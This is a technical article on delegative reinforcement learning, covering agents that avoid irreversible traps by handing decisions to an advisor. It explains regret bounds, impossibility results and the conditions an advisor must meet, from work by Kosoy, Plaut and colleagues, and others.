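# Delegative reinforcement learning: avoiding irreversible mistakes by asking an advisor

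## Irreversible mistakes, regret and the option to ask an advisor

Delegative reinforcement learning is a branch of learning theory about agents that can hand individual decisions to an advisor who knows the task better. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It takes an action, its surroundings change, it receives a numerical reward, and over many rounds it comes to favor the actions that have brought the most reward. Some errors can't be undone. A surgical robot may learn from cutting an artery, for example, but the patient may die. In the delegative setting, the agent can let the advisor, human or machine, take a step and watch what the advisor does. Researchers try to prove that such an agent loses little reward and delegates less often as it learns.

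### Rewards, policies and regret

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action. For a delivery robot, the state might record its position and battery charge, and the actions might be the directions it can drive. A policy is a rule that sets the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A learning agent's policy can depend on everything the agent has observed so far.

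At the start, the agent does not know the transition probabilities. Many agents in this literature are Bayesian, meaning they keep a list of hypotheses (candidate descriptions of the environment) and assign a probability to each. After every observation, they raise the probability of the hypotheses that made the observation likely and lower the others. The updated probabilities are the agent's posterior belief.

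To compare policies over an endless future, theorists usually give later rewards less weight. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, weights a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ. In the form that Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses, with every reward rₙ between 0 and 1, the discounted total U and the regret of a policy π are

U = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …)

Regret(π) = E[U | best policy] − E[U | π]

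where E stands for the expected value and the best policy is the one that someone who already knew the environment would follow. The factor 1 − γ keeps both quantities between 0 and 1. Most of the weight falls on roughly the first 1/(1 − γ) steps, the effective horizon, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps for γ = 0.999. A regret of 0.02 at γ = 0.999 therefore amounts to about 20 steps' worth of full reward.

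Every learner loses something while it is still ignorant. What one can reasonably demand is that the loss matter less and less as the horizon grows, so that regret in the formula above goes to zero as γ approaches 1. Other authors fix a number of steps T and add up the rewards without discounting. The matching demand is then sublinear regret: the total loss may grow, but more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. An agent whose total loss grows like the square root of T has lost 1,000 units after a million steps, or a thousandth of a unit per step. That is an excellent record if a unit is a late parcel and a terrible one if a unit is a death. Subconstant regret is the stricter standard for the second case, under which the total loss itself goes to zero as T grows. (The agent may know T in advance and adjust its caution to it.)

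### Traps

A trap is a state from which the best achievable long-run reward is permanently lower than it was before. To make "long-run" exact, Kosoy takes the highest value of U that any policy can reach from a given state and lets γ approach 1. If an action lowers this limit, no later action can make up the loss. A ten-step detour doesn't change the limit, because ten steps become negligible over a long enough future.

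Her example of how traps affect a learner uses only two environments. In the first, the agent starts in a state where it receives a reward of 1 per step, and it stays there as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever it does. The second environment is the same, but with a and b swapped. The agent knows that it is in one of the two environments but not which one.

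Suppose the agent's first action is a. In the first environment this is safe, and the agent learns which environment it is in and can keep taking a. In the mirror image it receives only the reward from the starting state, so its regret is γ. Starting with b swaps the two outcomes. Choosing at random does not help much either. If the agent takes a with probability p, its regret is at least (1 − p)γ in the first environment and pγ in the mirror image. These bounds sum to γ, so in at least one environment the regret is γ/2 or more, which is 0.495 when γ = 0.99. Lengthening the horizon does not reduce this loss.

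The difficulty is that a wrong first step cannot be undone, even though one step is enough to learn which environment the agent is in. Mistakes matter much less on a machine with two levers, where one always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and no pull affects the next. An agent that tries the wrong lever first has a regret of 1 − γ, which is only 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and goes to zero as the horizon grows. An agent that falls into the trap gets the same information but can never use it to earn more reward.

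An agent can also be too cautious. If it takes seriously the chance that any untried action is a trap, it may never try anything, and so may miss most of the available reward. Kosoy's first post on delegation, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), calls this failure "Bayesian paranoia" and contrasts it with the danger of falling into traps. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes the same two environments with Heaven and Hell as the outcomes. It treats how an agent should act when traps may exist as a big open question, and gives death as the most notable real-world trap.

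### Two ways around the problem, and where they fail

Most theorists have obtained their guarantees by keeping traps out of the model. Some assume that there are none. In a communicating MDP, for example, the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. Others work with episodic learning, in which the environment returns to its starting state after each episode. The mirror-image pair is then easy, because the agent takes the wrong action in at most one episode.

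A subtler version leaves the damage in place and changes how regret is measured. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes this as defining regret relative to prior errors. At each point, the agent is compared with the best policy from its current state, even if a better policy would have avoided that state. An agent that falls into the zero-reward state on its first move earns 0 from then on, but so does the best policy from there, so the measured loss stops growing and the agent counts as a success. Kosoy observes that algorithms with low regret in this weaker sense, if they work for broad enough classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they never stop trying actions at random.

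The episodic theory does not suit an operation on a patient or the control of a spaceship, which are among Kosoy's examples. A surgeon's error does not disappear at the end of an episode, and a hospital would not accept a measure that left it out. An agent can instead make its fatal mistakes in a simulator, and where the simulator is faithful, as it is for a board game, the episodic theory is the right one. Kosoy limits her argument to tasks where the simulation misses some of the intricacies of the physical world. Plaut and his co-authors argue more broadly that a sufficiently general agent will always meet situations after deployment that no laboratory prepared it for. No theorem proves this judgement about the limits of simulators, but the history of machine learning models in unfamiliar conditions gives it some weight.

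If the agent can neither rule out traps nor safely discover them by experience, knowledge about them has to come from outside. Some researchers assume that the agent starts with exact safety constraints or a policy known to be safe, but for many tasks nobody can write such a specification. People who perform the task well have this knowledge, but Kosoy points out that much of it is complicated, hard to formalise and partly intuitive. She proposes letting the agent draw on that knowledge one decision at a time.

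### What happens when the agent delegates

In each round of Kosoy's 2019 protocol, the agent observes the current state and then either picks an ordinary action or uses its one special action, "delegate". If it delegates, the advisor picks an ordinary action, and the environment responds exactly as it would have if the agent had picked that action itself. The agent then sees which action the advisor took, along with the new state and its reward.

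When the agent delegates, it gives up control of that step and any reward it would have gained by acting better than the advisor. A designer can also add an explicit penalty for each delegation to reflect the advisor's time. In return, the agent learns from both the effect of the action and the fact that the advisor chose it, so its hypotheses describe the advisor as well as the environment.

The agent can resolve the mirror-image pair by delegating its first move to an advisor who knows the environment and never enters a trap. If the advisor takes a, the agent can rule out the hypothesis that a is fatal and take a by itself from then on, and likewise for b. The agent delegates once and has zero regret. This depends on the advisor being as described, and a large part of the theory concerns the exact conditions an advisor must meet.

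Plaut and his co-authors use "mentor" and "query" for what Kosoy calls "advisor" and "delegation"; this section uses "advisor" throughout. Plaut et al.'s 2025 protocol separates asking from acting. The agent sees the state, decides whether to query the advisor, learns the advisor's action if it did, and then chooses its own. It could in principle ignore the advisor's answer.

A successful agent keeps both its regret and its number of delegations small. Delegations should grow more slowly than the number of steps, so that the agent comes to manage on its own. Either quantity is easy to control if the other is neglected. An agent that never delegates again faces the two environments without help. The regret of an agent that always delegates depends on the reference policy. Plaut and his co-authors compare the agent with the advisor, so permanent delegation gives zero regret, and the limit on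 queries makes the problem hard. Kosoy compares the agent with the best possible policy and requires less of the advisor, who must avoid traps but may otherwise choose badly most of the time. In an environment without traps, even an advisor who acts at random can satisfy her conditions. An agent that always copied such an advisor would keep losing a fixed share of the reward however long the horizon, so her agent has to learn to do better than its advisor.

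An agent sees the reward for an action only after taking it, which is too late if the action leads into a trap. An advisor's action gives the agent evidence about safety without exposing it to that risk. If the advisor never enters traps, any action it takes in a state is safe in that state. However, the advisor's choice does not show whether the other actions are deadly or just as good, or how much reward the chosen action will bring. An agent that observes both the advisor's actions and rewards can use the former to learn which actions are safe and the latter to learn which safe actions bring the most reward.

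In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that sees no rewards. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, and they argue that in real life one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The agent can therefore learn only from the advisor's actions, and can at best be nearly as safe as the advisor. Because its losses are chances of catastrophe, they require subconstant regret.

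### From "ask for help" to regret bounds

Programs that ask for advice are much older than these guarantees. Clouse (1996), in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, a dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, combined learning from a teacher with learning from reward. A technical report with the same title followed in 1997, and Kosoy credits it with the setting she works in, which Clouse called "ask for help". Clouse's learner asked either at a steady rate throughout training or when it was unsure, meaning that its value estimates for the available actions were close. The second rule goes wrong in mazes, where most moves are about equally good, so the estimates can be close even when the learner knows the maze well. Later researchers tried other signals, such as how far the current state was from states the agent had already visited.

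Kosoy, then a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, brought regret bounds to the setting. In her first post of 2017, only the advisor knew the reward, so the agent had to infer what was worth pursuing from the advisor's choices. This required the advisor to be nearly rational at every step. That October, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) let the agent observe the reward. The advisor then only had to avoid catastrophic actions and have some positive probability of taking a nearly optimal one, although Kosoy restricted the proof to finite MDPs. The 2019 paper, written for a workshop on safe machine learning, gives the result in its standard form. To the best of her knowledge, nobody had previously proved a regret bound for an agent that avoids traps with human help. In its announcement, *New paper* (2019),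 MIRI presents the work as a step towards learning systems with a human in the loop and formal safety guarantees, but acknowledges that the models still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions.

One of those simplifications is that the agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. In 2024, the group around Plaut and Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to do without such a list. Their agent assumes that an action the advisor approved in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. They also proved that asking rarely is not enough in general to avoid catastrophe, even with a perfectly safe advisor. Their first paper covered only how to avoid catastrophe. Their 2025 paper added the pursuit of reward, in environments with infinitely many states, some of which the agent can never leave.

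## Proofs of what no learner can guarantee

Without help, no learner can guarantee success in the mirror-image environments. Those environments are tiny, but researchers have proved negative results in much larger models too, including some in which the agent can consult an advisor who never makes a mistake. The proofs use environments that the agent cannot tell apart in time, so any positive guarantee must rest on an assumption that excludes them.

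### Learning alone

A Bayesian agent tries an unfamiliar action only if its prior, the set of probabilities it starts with, makes the attempt look worthwhile. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much this prior can matter for AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI gives some probability to every computable environment and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

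This construction starts from any computable policy π, however bad. It gives a large share of the prior to an environment that behaves exactly as the agent's original beliefs predict while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent does anything else. If this environment has weight 1/2 and the original beliefs have weight ε/2, the agent believes in it with probability 1/(1 + ε). That probability never changes while the agent follows π, because the original beliefs predict the same observations. With ε = 0.05, the agent is 95% sure that deviating would leave it with zero reward from then on. It expects at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.048, from deviating, so it keeps following π as long as it expects more than 0.05 from doing so, as it would if π earned just 6% of the maximum reward.

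Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. The agent reasons correctly, since obedience is the best choice given its beliefs. Nobody would pick such a prior on purpose, and the theorem shows only that bad priors exist. But a Bayesian agent can also give up on an action under quite moderate beliefs. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows this with a small example. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns probability 1/2 to the date never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, one early try of the second action is worth the risk because it raises the expected total from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 102/103 sure that the date will never come. Another try is then worth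 at most 0.455, against 0.5 for the safe action, so the agent never tries again. If the date was step 150, the agent forgoes half of the available reward from then on.

A designer can avoid this by building an agent that always keeps exploring. The usual standard for such agents is asymptotic optimality, which requires that in every computable environment, the agent's expected future reward approaches the best still possible from its current situation. This standard is weak because, like regret relative to prior errors, it ignores past ruin. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduces an agent called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more, and proves that Inq meets the standard if its horizon is bounded.

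Cohen and colleagues proved that, for agents of this kind, any given event eventually happens or becomes inaccessible with probability 1, assuming that the true environment offers no way to collect near-maximal reward forever. "Inaccessible" means that the agent no longer keeps meeting recognizable situations in which some plan of fixed length would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or permanently unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the latter condition incapacitated, because a person or an autopilot could lose this ability only by losing a great many others.

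The proof supposes that an agent tries some plan a finite number of times in a situation that keeps recurring, and then stops. Some computable environment matches the true one in everything so far, but in it one more attempt would bring maximal reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that environment too, so it cannot stop. It must therefore keep trying every computable plan forever, including the dangerous ones. If a plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is less than one in 20,000. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

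The theorem does not specify when the destruction happens, and an agent might work well for a very long time first. It also does not apply to a chess program, which has no means of destroying itself. More importantly, it covers only agents that must succeed in every computable environment, so the proof no longer holds if the designer can rule out some of those environments in advance. Kosoy notes in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that prior knowledge limits what one can guarantee. Cohen and colleagues respond by designing an agent that leaves all its exploration to an advisor.

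### Asking too rarely

An advisor can supply the missing knowledge, but only when the agent asks. Plaut and colleagues proved that for any algorithm whose number of queries grows more slowly than the number of steps T, the worst-case probability of avoiding catastrophe for all T steps goes to zero as T grows, even though the advisor would avoid catastrophe with certainty.

The proof uses simple environments. Each input (what the agent observes at a step) is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of everything that came before. The agent has two actions. An action's payoff is its probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and it depends only on the action and the input. If the agent takes the action that the advisor chose for an input x′ when the actual input is x, its payoff differs from that of the advisor's action at x by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where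 L is a fixed constant. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization.

To build an environment, divide the interval from 0 to 1 into f sections of equal width and toss a coin for each section to decide which action is safe there. The safe action has a payoff of 1. The wrong action also has a payoff of 1 at the edges of the section, but its payoff falls in a straight line towards the middle, where it reaches

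1 − L/(2f)

This is the lowest value the similarity assumption allows, because the middle of a section is only 1/(2f) from an edge. Both actions are harmless at the edges, so the safe action can switch from one section to the next without a sudden jump in risk. An answer from the advisor shows which action is safe in one section but gives no information about the others, so the agent can only guess in sections where it has never asked.

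Everything now depends on the number of sections. With too few, the agent can ask once in each and never go wrong. With too many, the sections are so narrow that even a wrong action does almost no harm. Suppose that the agent has asked in only a small fraction of the sections. It is then wrong on about half of the steps, and the average payoff of a wrong action is 1 − L/(4f), so

probability of survival ≈ (1 − L/(4f))^(T/2) ≈ exp(−LT/(8f))

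Setting f = T, which gives one section per step, yields only a constant loss. The T in the exponent cancels, so the probability of survival is about exp(−L/8), or 88% for L = 1, however large T is. The agent still makes mistakes on half of its steps, but the risk from each mistake falls in proportion to 1/T while the number of mistakes grows in proportion to T.

Plaut and colleagues instead set f to about √(qT), which lies between the number of queries q and the number of steps T. If q grows more slowly than T, f grows faster than q, so most sections never receive a query. But f also grows more slowly than T, so the exponent LT/(8f) increases without limit. For example, if L = 1 and the agent asks 100 times in a million steps, f is 10,000 and at least 99% of the sections receive no query. The average wrong action carries a risk of one in 40,000, and the agent takes about half a million of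 them, so its probability of survival is about exp(−12.5), or four in a million.

The full proof makes this estimate rigorous by concentrating on inputs near the middle of a section, where a wrong action loses at least L/(4f). In each section without a query, the agent's most frequent action is wrong with probability one half, because its choices there are independent of the coin toss. The agent therefore does badly on average over the tosses, so at least one outcome of the tosses is at least as bad for it as that average.

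If regret is the advisor's probability of survival minus the agent's, the worst-case regret tends to 1, its maximum. The final version of the paper instead defines regret as the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. This regret is unbounded, and in the worst case it grows at least in proportion to L√(T/(q + 1)), where q is now the largest expected number of queries in any of the environments. Plaut and colleagues conclude that an algorithm either needs extensive supervision or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

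The sections get narrower as T grows, so the proof uses a different environment for each horizon and does not describe a single environment in which every algorithm eventually fails. The decline can also be slow. If f is √(qT) and an agent asks T^0.9 times, which is still sublinear, the exponent is only about T^0.05/8, which does not reach 12.5 until T is around 10^40.

The result also depends on the agent being unable to see its payoffs. If it could see them, one try in the interior of each section would reveal the safe action. In the example with 10,000 sections, about 5,000 of those tries would be wrong, each with an average risk of one in 40,000, so the total risk would be about one in eight. That is far from safe, but it does not grow with T. The agent would learn very little from survival alone, because it meets each section only about 100 times, and even if it chose wrongly every time,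 the chance of a catastrophe in that section would be only 0.25%.

Finally, the advisor's policy in this construction is extremely complicated. A common measure of complexity, the VC dimension of a class of policies, is the largest number of inputs to which the policies in the class can assign every possible combination of actions. Here it equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit as T does. When the class of possible advisor policies has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated in any one place, an algorithm can use local generalization to achieve both vanishing regret and a vanishing rate of queries.

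### A simple rule without similarity

In an appendix, Plaut and colleagues show that a simple advisor is not enough without local generalization. The advisor in this proof takes action 1 when the input falls within one particular interval and action 0 everywhere else. The class of such policies has a VC dimension of only 2, because an interval can pick out any subset of two points but cannot contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. Inputs are again drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. In ordinary online learning, where no mistake is fatal, an agent can learn such a rule with a sublinear number of errors.

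Without local generalization, payoffs can change abruptly. Suppose the payoff is 1 if the agent's action matches the advisor's and 0 otherwise, so a single mismatch guarantees catastrophe. The construction divides the line into f sections as before, with f between the number of queries and T, and picks one section at random where the advisor takes action 1. A query in any other section shows only that the queried section is not the chosen one.

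With a million steps, 100 queries and 10,000 sections, the agent has at most a 1% chance of querying the special section. About 100 inputs fall into that section. If the agent's queries miss it and the agent plays action 0 in every section where it has not asked, the first of these inputs is fatal. If it ever plays action 1 in one of those sections, it survives only if it has guessed the right one out of at least 9,900. Its overall probability of survival is therefore about 1%, and this goes to zero as T grows. An agent that always played 0 would end in catastrophe even though it agreed with the advisor on about 999,900 of the million steps, which is nearly perfect by the standard of average loss per step.

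This shows that an agent with a simple policy class still needs some method of carrying the advisor's judgement from one input to another, but not that the method must depend on distance. Plaut and colleagues name Bayesian inference as a possible alternative, but avoid it because they doubt that an agent could do the computation in complex environments. A Bayesian agent does not need similarity between inputs if its hypotheses already connect the advisor's behavior in one place with what is safe in another. The hypotheses in the example with the special section do not make this connection as long as every section remains equally likely to be the special one.

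### Small errors that add up too late

Kosoy believed her October 2017 guarantee for finite MDPs would extend to a much larger class of environments, but not to all environments. The following month she gave a counterexample in which a "sane" advisor (one who avoids traps and is sometimes optimal) does not help the learner.

The agent has three actions, a, b and c, where c stands for "commit". In environment A, it receives no reward until it takes c for the first time. If it first takes c after τ steps, then over roughly the next τ steps it receives a reward of 1 with a probability equal to the share of a among its first τ actions. After that, it never receives another reward. Environment B is the same, except that the probability equals the share of b.

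In environment A, the best plan is to take action a for a while and then commit. Committing after τ steps of a yields a discounted total of about γ^τ − γ^(2τ), which reaches its maximum of about 1/4 when γ^τ = 1/2. The best time to commit is therefore after roughly 0.69/(1 − γ) steps, which is 69 steps for γ = 0.99 and 693 for γ = 0.999. The best plan in environment B is the same, with b in place of a.

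Suppose that the advisor knows which environment this is and when to commit, but tosses a coin between a and b until then. Kosoy argues that this advisor counts as sane. At every step before committing, the advisor takes the optimal action with probability 1/2 and otherwise makes a small error. A single b among 693 actions lowers the later reward rate by 1/693 for 693 steps, so the total loss is about one step's worth of reward. The definition has to allow errors of this size, because only an advisor close to fully rational would never make them.

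The coin tosses hide the one fact the agent needs. Before anyone commits, neither environment gives any reward, and the advisor behaves the same way in both. The advisor's decision to commit can depend on the actions taken so far, so it might reveal something, but it never comes before about 0.69/(1 − γ) steps have passed in either environment. Whatever the agent does in that time, on average at least half of its choices are wrong in one of the two environments. Once it has committed, it can no longer change its record, and even if it discovers the truth just before committing, most of the time that mattered has passed. Its regret in that environment therefore stays above a fixed amount however long the horizon is.

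This cannot happen at ever longer horizons in a fixed finite MDP. The counterexample requires an environment whose state records how often the agent took each action over a period that grows with the horizon, and a fixed number of states cannot store such a count. Kosoy's 2019 paper explains that in a finite MDP, an error that does not lead into a trap loses only a limited number of steps' worth of reward, however long the horizon. An agent with a sane advisor can therefore find out which of the safe actions are good without losing too much reward. A guarantee for sane advisors thus needs some limit on how long small errors can build up unseen before an irreversible step makes them matter. Kosoy believed, but did not state as a theorem, that finite models in which the agent observes only part of the state would qualify, along with some infinite models that have enough geometric structure.

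She also considered instead a stronger assumption about the advisor, that it never makes small errors whose harm comes far in the future, but suspected that this might be too strict to be useful. Her first theorem on delegation had already made a similarly strong assumption, that the advisor is nearly rational, to cover environments that are not MDPs.

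## What must be assumed about the advisor

An advisor can help an agent avoid irreversible mistakes only if the advisor's choices carry information about which actions are safe. Kosoy began with a strong version of this requirement and then weakened it. She describes this as her usual method in a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, where she says she makes as many simplifying assumptions as she needs while keeping some of the core difficulty, then relaxes them once she has a solution. Under the weaker assumptions, either the agent must observe more or the theorem gives a weaker guarantee.

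### An approximately rational advisor

In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, only the advisor knows the reward, so Kosoy requires the advisor to favor better actions at every step, by a margin that depends on how much better they are.

Let V be the highest expected discounted total that any policy can still achieve, and Q(a) the highest total it can achieve after first taking action a. The difference V − Q(a) is the loss from taking a. An advisor is strictly β-rational if, in every situation and for every action a,

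P(a) ≤ exp(−β(V − Q(a))) × P(a*)

where P gives the advisor's probabilities and a* is the advisor's most likely action. Costly actions must be exponentially rarer than a*, and a larger β means a more reliable advisor. Applying the inequality to a* itself shows that its loss must be zero. The advisor's favorite action is therefore always one of the best available, although it may be only slightly more likely than a worse one. (Plain β-rationality adds a condition about events that corrupt the advisor.)

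The theorem uses a parameter t, roughly the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), and requires β to grow faster than t^(2/3). The discounted total always lies between 0 and 1, so a wasted step lowers it by about 1/t, while a trap lowers it by a fixed share however large t is. The condition is therefore very strict about traps and lenient about wasted steps.

Kosoy's example has three actions: a trap that reduces the reward to 0 forever, a wasteful action that uses up a step, and a good action that earns a reward of 1. If t = 10,000 and β = t^(3/4) = 1,000, the advisor may take the trap at most about e^(−1000) times as often as the good action, which in practice means never. But it may take the wasteful action e^(−0.1), or 0.90, times as often as the good one. An agent that always delegated to such an advisor would waste almost half of its steps and so earn little more than half of the available reward.

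Suppose the agent knows the three effects the buttons have but not which button has which effect, which leaves six hypotheses. It can delegate until it is clear which button the advisor presses most often, and press that button itself from then on. Its regret goes to zero as t grows, even though it never sees a reward.

The condition allows quite erratic advisors. A soft maximizer chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(c × value), where c is a constant. If rewards depend only on the latest action and observation, an advisor who soft-maximizes the next reward has a β that grows in proportion to t, which is faster than the theorem requires. With c = 1, this advisor is only 2.7 times as likely to choose an action with a reward of 1 as an action with a reward of 0. Such an environment has no traps, however, and an advisor who looks only one step ahead does not meet the condition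 in environments that do.

### Where the exponent 2/3 comes from

The agent in the proof acts alone if some action has an expected loss below a threshold u/β, where the designer chooses u. Otherwise, it delegates. When it acts alone, it loses at most u/β per step, or about tu/β over the effective horizon.

Delegating also causes some loss, because the advisor makes mistakes. An action with loss ℓ contributes at most ℓ × exp(−βℓ) to the expected loss. This product is largest at ℓ = 1/β, where it equals 1/(eβ). The expected loss from a delegation is therefore at most a constant times 1/β, since large mistakes are rare and small ones do little harm.

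The agent delegates only if every action seems to lose too much value on average over its hypotheses, which means that the hypotheses disagree about what is good. Whichever hypothesis is true, the advisor favors actions that are good under it, so its choice helps the agent tell the hypotheses apart. Kosoy proves that each delegation yields information of at least order u². The agent starts with limited uncertainty (ln N for N equally likely hypotheses), so it delegates at most about 1/u² times. Similarly, in the button example, it takes about 1/u² observations to notice that one button is more popular than another by a margin of u.

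Leaving out constants, the total loss is

(tu + 1/u²)/β

A smaller u makes the agent's own actions safer but leads to more delegations. The two terms are equal at u = t^(−1/3), where each is t^(2/3), so the total loss is about t^(2/3)/β. This goes to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3). A reader's comment under *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains the exponent in the same way. In the full proof, the agent also discards hypotheses whose probability falls below u. The chance of discarding the true one adds a term of order t^(−1/3), which also goes to zero.

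For t = 1,000,000 and β = t, this gives about 10,000 delegations and a loss of 0.01 from each source. But the constants are large. With three buttons and six hypotheses, the proof's bound on the number of delegations is about 323 × t^(2/3), which exceeds t until t reaches about 34 million. Kosoy shows that a β above t^(2/3) is enough for learning, but not that learning is impossible with a less rational advisor.

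### Why a soft maximizer may enter traps

A commenter named Tom objected that an advisor who is a soft maximizer takes every action with some positive probability, including those that lead into traps. An agent that relied on such an advisor would sometimes fall into a trap, so its total loss would grow in proportion to time.

Kosoy replied that the probability is positive but goes to zero as t grows. In the example with three buttons, it falls faster than exp(−t^(2/3)), while the agent delegates only about t^(2/3) times. Falling into a trap can lose at most the whole discounted total, which is 1, so the expected loss from traps goes to zero along with the risk. Tom's argument is valid for a fixed policy that runs for longer and longer, because if that policy has a probability p of entering a trap, its total loss is at least proportional to pt. In Kosoy's setting, both the agent and the advisor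 adjust their policies to t, so p shrinks as t grows and pt grows more slowly than t.

This answers the objection, but only by requiring the advisor to be more careful when the agent's horizon is longer. A surgeon advising the agent wouldn't make fewer fatal mistakes because the discount factor had changed. Suppose the advisor enters a trap once in a million delegations. At t = 10^6, the agent delegates 10,000 times and the risk is 1%. At t = 10^9, it delegates about a million times and the risk is 63%. So for an advisor with a fixed error rate, the assumption can hold only up to some horizon.

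### A merely sane advisor

In the October 2017 post by Kosoy, the agent observes the reward, so the advisor mainly has to show which actions are safe. In the version that Kosoy published in 2019, an advisor for a finite MDP is ε-sane if it meets two conditions in every state:

1. Every action that the advisor takes with positive probability preserves the best achievable long-run reward.
2. The advisor takes some long-run optimal action with a probability greater than ε.

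"Long-run optimal" here means optimal for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. The 2017 definition is slightly weaker. Under it, an action is good enough if it is best in the first two terms of its value, written as a power series in 1 − γ. A trap lowers the constant term, and a wasted step lowers the coefficient of 1 − γ. Receiving a single reward one step late changes only the (1 − γ)² term, so an action that causes this delay can be good enough under the 2017 definition but not under the later one.

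A sane advisor can be almost arbitrarily inefficient but must never make a fatal mistake. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction where it can take the direct road, make a ten-step detour, wait, or drive down a flight of stairs and break. An advisor who takes the direct road 2% of the time and otherwise waits or makes the detour can be sane with ε = 0.01. An advisor who almost always takes the direct road but drives down the stairs once in a million times is not sane for any ε.

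Both conditions are necessary. If the advisor might never take the direct road even when it is the best choice, the robot could not tell whether the road was deadly or the advisor just disliked it, and it would have no safe way to find out. The second condition makes the advisor's avoidance informative. If the direct road were optimal, an advisor with ε = 0.01 would have less than a 0.7% chance of never taking it in 500 delegations at that junction. So if the advisor never takes it, the robot can conclude with some confidence that it loses nothing by avoiding the road.

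Kosoy uses a multi-armed bandit, a machine with several levers and no traps, to show how little a sane advisor may contribute. An advisor who pulls levers at random is sane as long as ε is less than one divided by the number of levers. With ten levers, one of which always pays 1 while the others pay nothing, an agent that always delegates to this advisor earns 0.1 per step, so its regret is 0.9 at every discount factor. An agent that delegates until the advisor pulls the paying lever, and then keeps pulling it, loses about nine steps' worth of reward on average, which is a regret of about 0.009 at γ = 0.999.

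Neither sanity nor β-rationality implies the other, although Kosoy presents sanity as the weaker requirement in her comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. Her reason is that a sane advisor need only sometimes take the best action, whereas a β-rational advisor must take it more often than any other. But sanity is also stricter about safety. The random lever-puller is sane without being β-rational for any positive β, and a soft maximizer facing a trap can be β-rational without being sane.

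The definition is more demanding than it looks because "in every state" includes states that only the agent would ever bring about. In a discussion of Kosoy's research agenda, a critic gave the example of an agent halfway through building a nuclear reactor that the advisor doesn't understand. Even an advisor that acts sensibly when left alone might be unable to take over the project safely. Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep a diary of its reasoning, which the agent would treat as part of the environment. A sane advisor would not build a reactor without writing an explanation of how it works, so an agent restricted to what the advisor might do would have to write one too. The critic replied that this amounts to requiring the agent to be transparent. Kosoy hoped for a formal analysis of the idea but did not offer one there.

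### Lower standards for the advisor

If the advisor never takes the best action, the agent can aim for the best of what the advisor does take. In a 2019 discussion of *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Kosoy proposes requiring only that the advisor take some "good enough" action with a small probability, and comparing the agent with the best policy made up of such actions. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, a follow-up to her October 2017 post, had already proved a lemma of this kind. The lemma assumes that the advisor takes a reference policy's action with a probability above ε, and never takes an action that leaves the reference policy worse off in the long run. The agent's shortfall against the reference policy then goes to zero as the horizon grows. For example, if the robot's advisor never uses a certain tunnel, the robot can still learn the best route that avoids it.

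If the world is already in danger, and each step carries some probability of disaster until somebody acts, any delay lowers the best achievable long-run reward. A sane advisor would then have to know the best response and carry it out at once, so it would hardly need the agent. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* therefore separates safe states from dangerous ones. In safe states the advisor must still avoid every long-term loss, but in dangerous states the environment and the advisor may each depart from acceptable behavior with probability δ per step.

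In the example that accompanies the theorem, the danger lasts until someone enters and confirms the right string of n binary digits. Each step before that brings disaster with probability δ, and confirming a wrong string brings it at once. The advisor adds and deletes digits at random. When it completes a string, it confirms the right one with probability ε and almost always starts deleting a wrong one. For n = 30 and δ = n^(−5), or about one in 24 million, the advisor needs on the order of a billion steps and will almost certainly reach disaster first. Someone who knew the string could enter it with a risk of about one in 800,000.

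The agent starts with a fixed number of candidate strings, so it can enter one and delegate to see whether the advisor confirms it. As n grows, the agent's probability of disaster goes to zero while the advisor's goes to 1. An advisor who can recognize a solution but not find one is therefore enough in this setting. But the proven bound on the agent's risk falls only like n^(−1/4), which is 0.43 at n = 30 before any constant factor.

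### Must every state be reachable?

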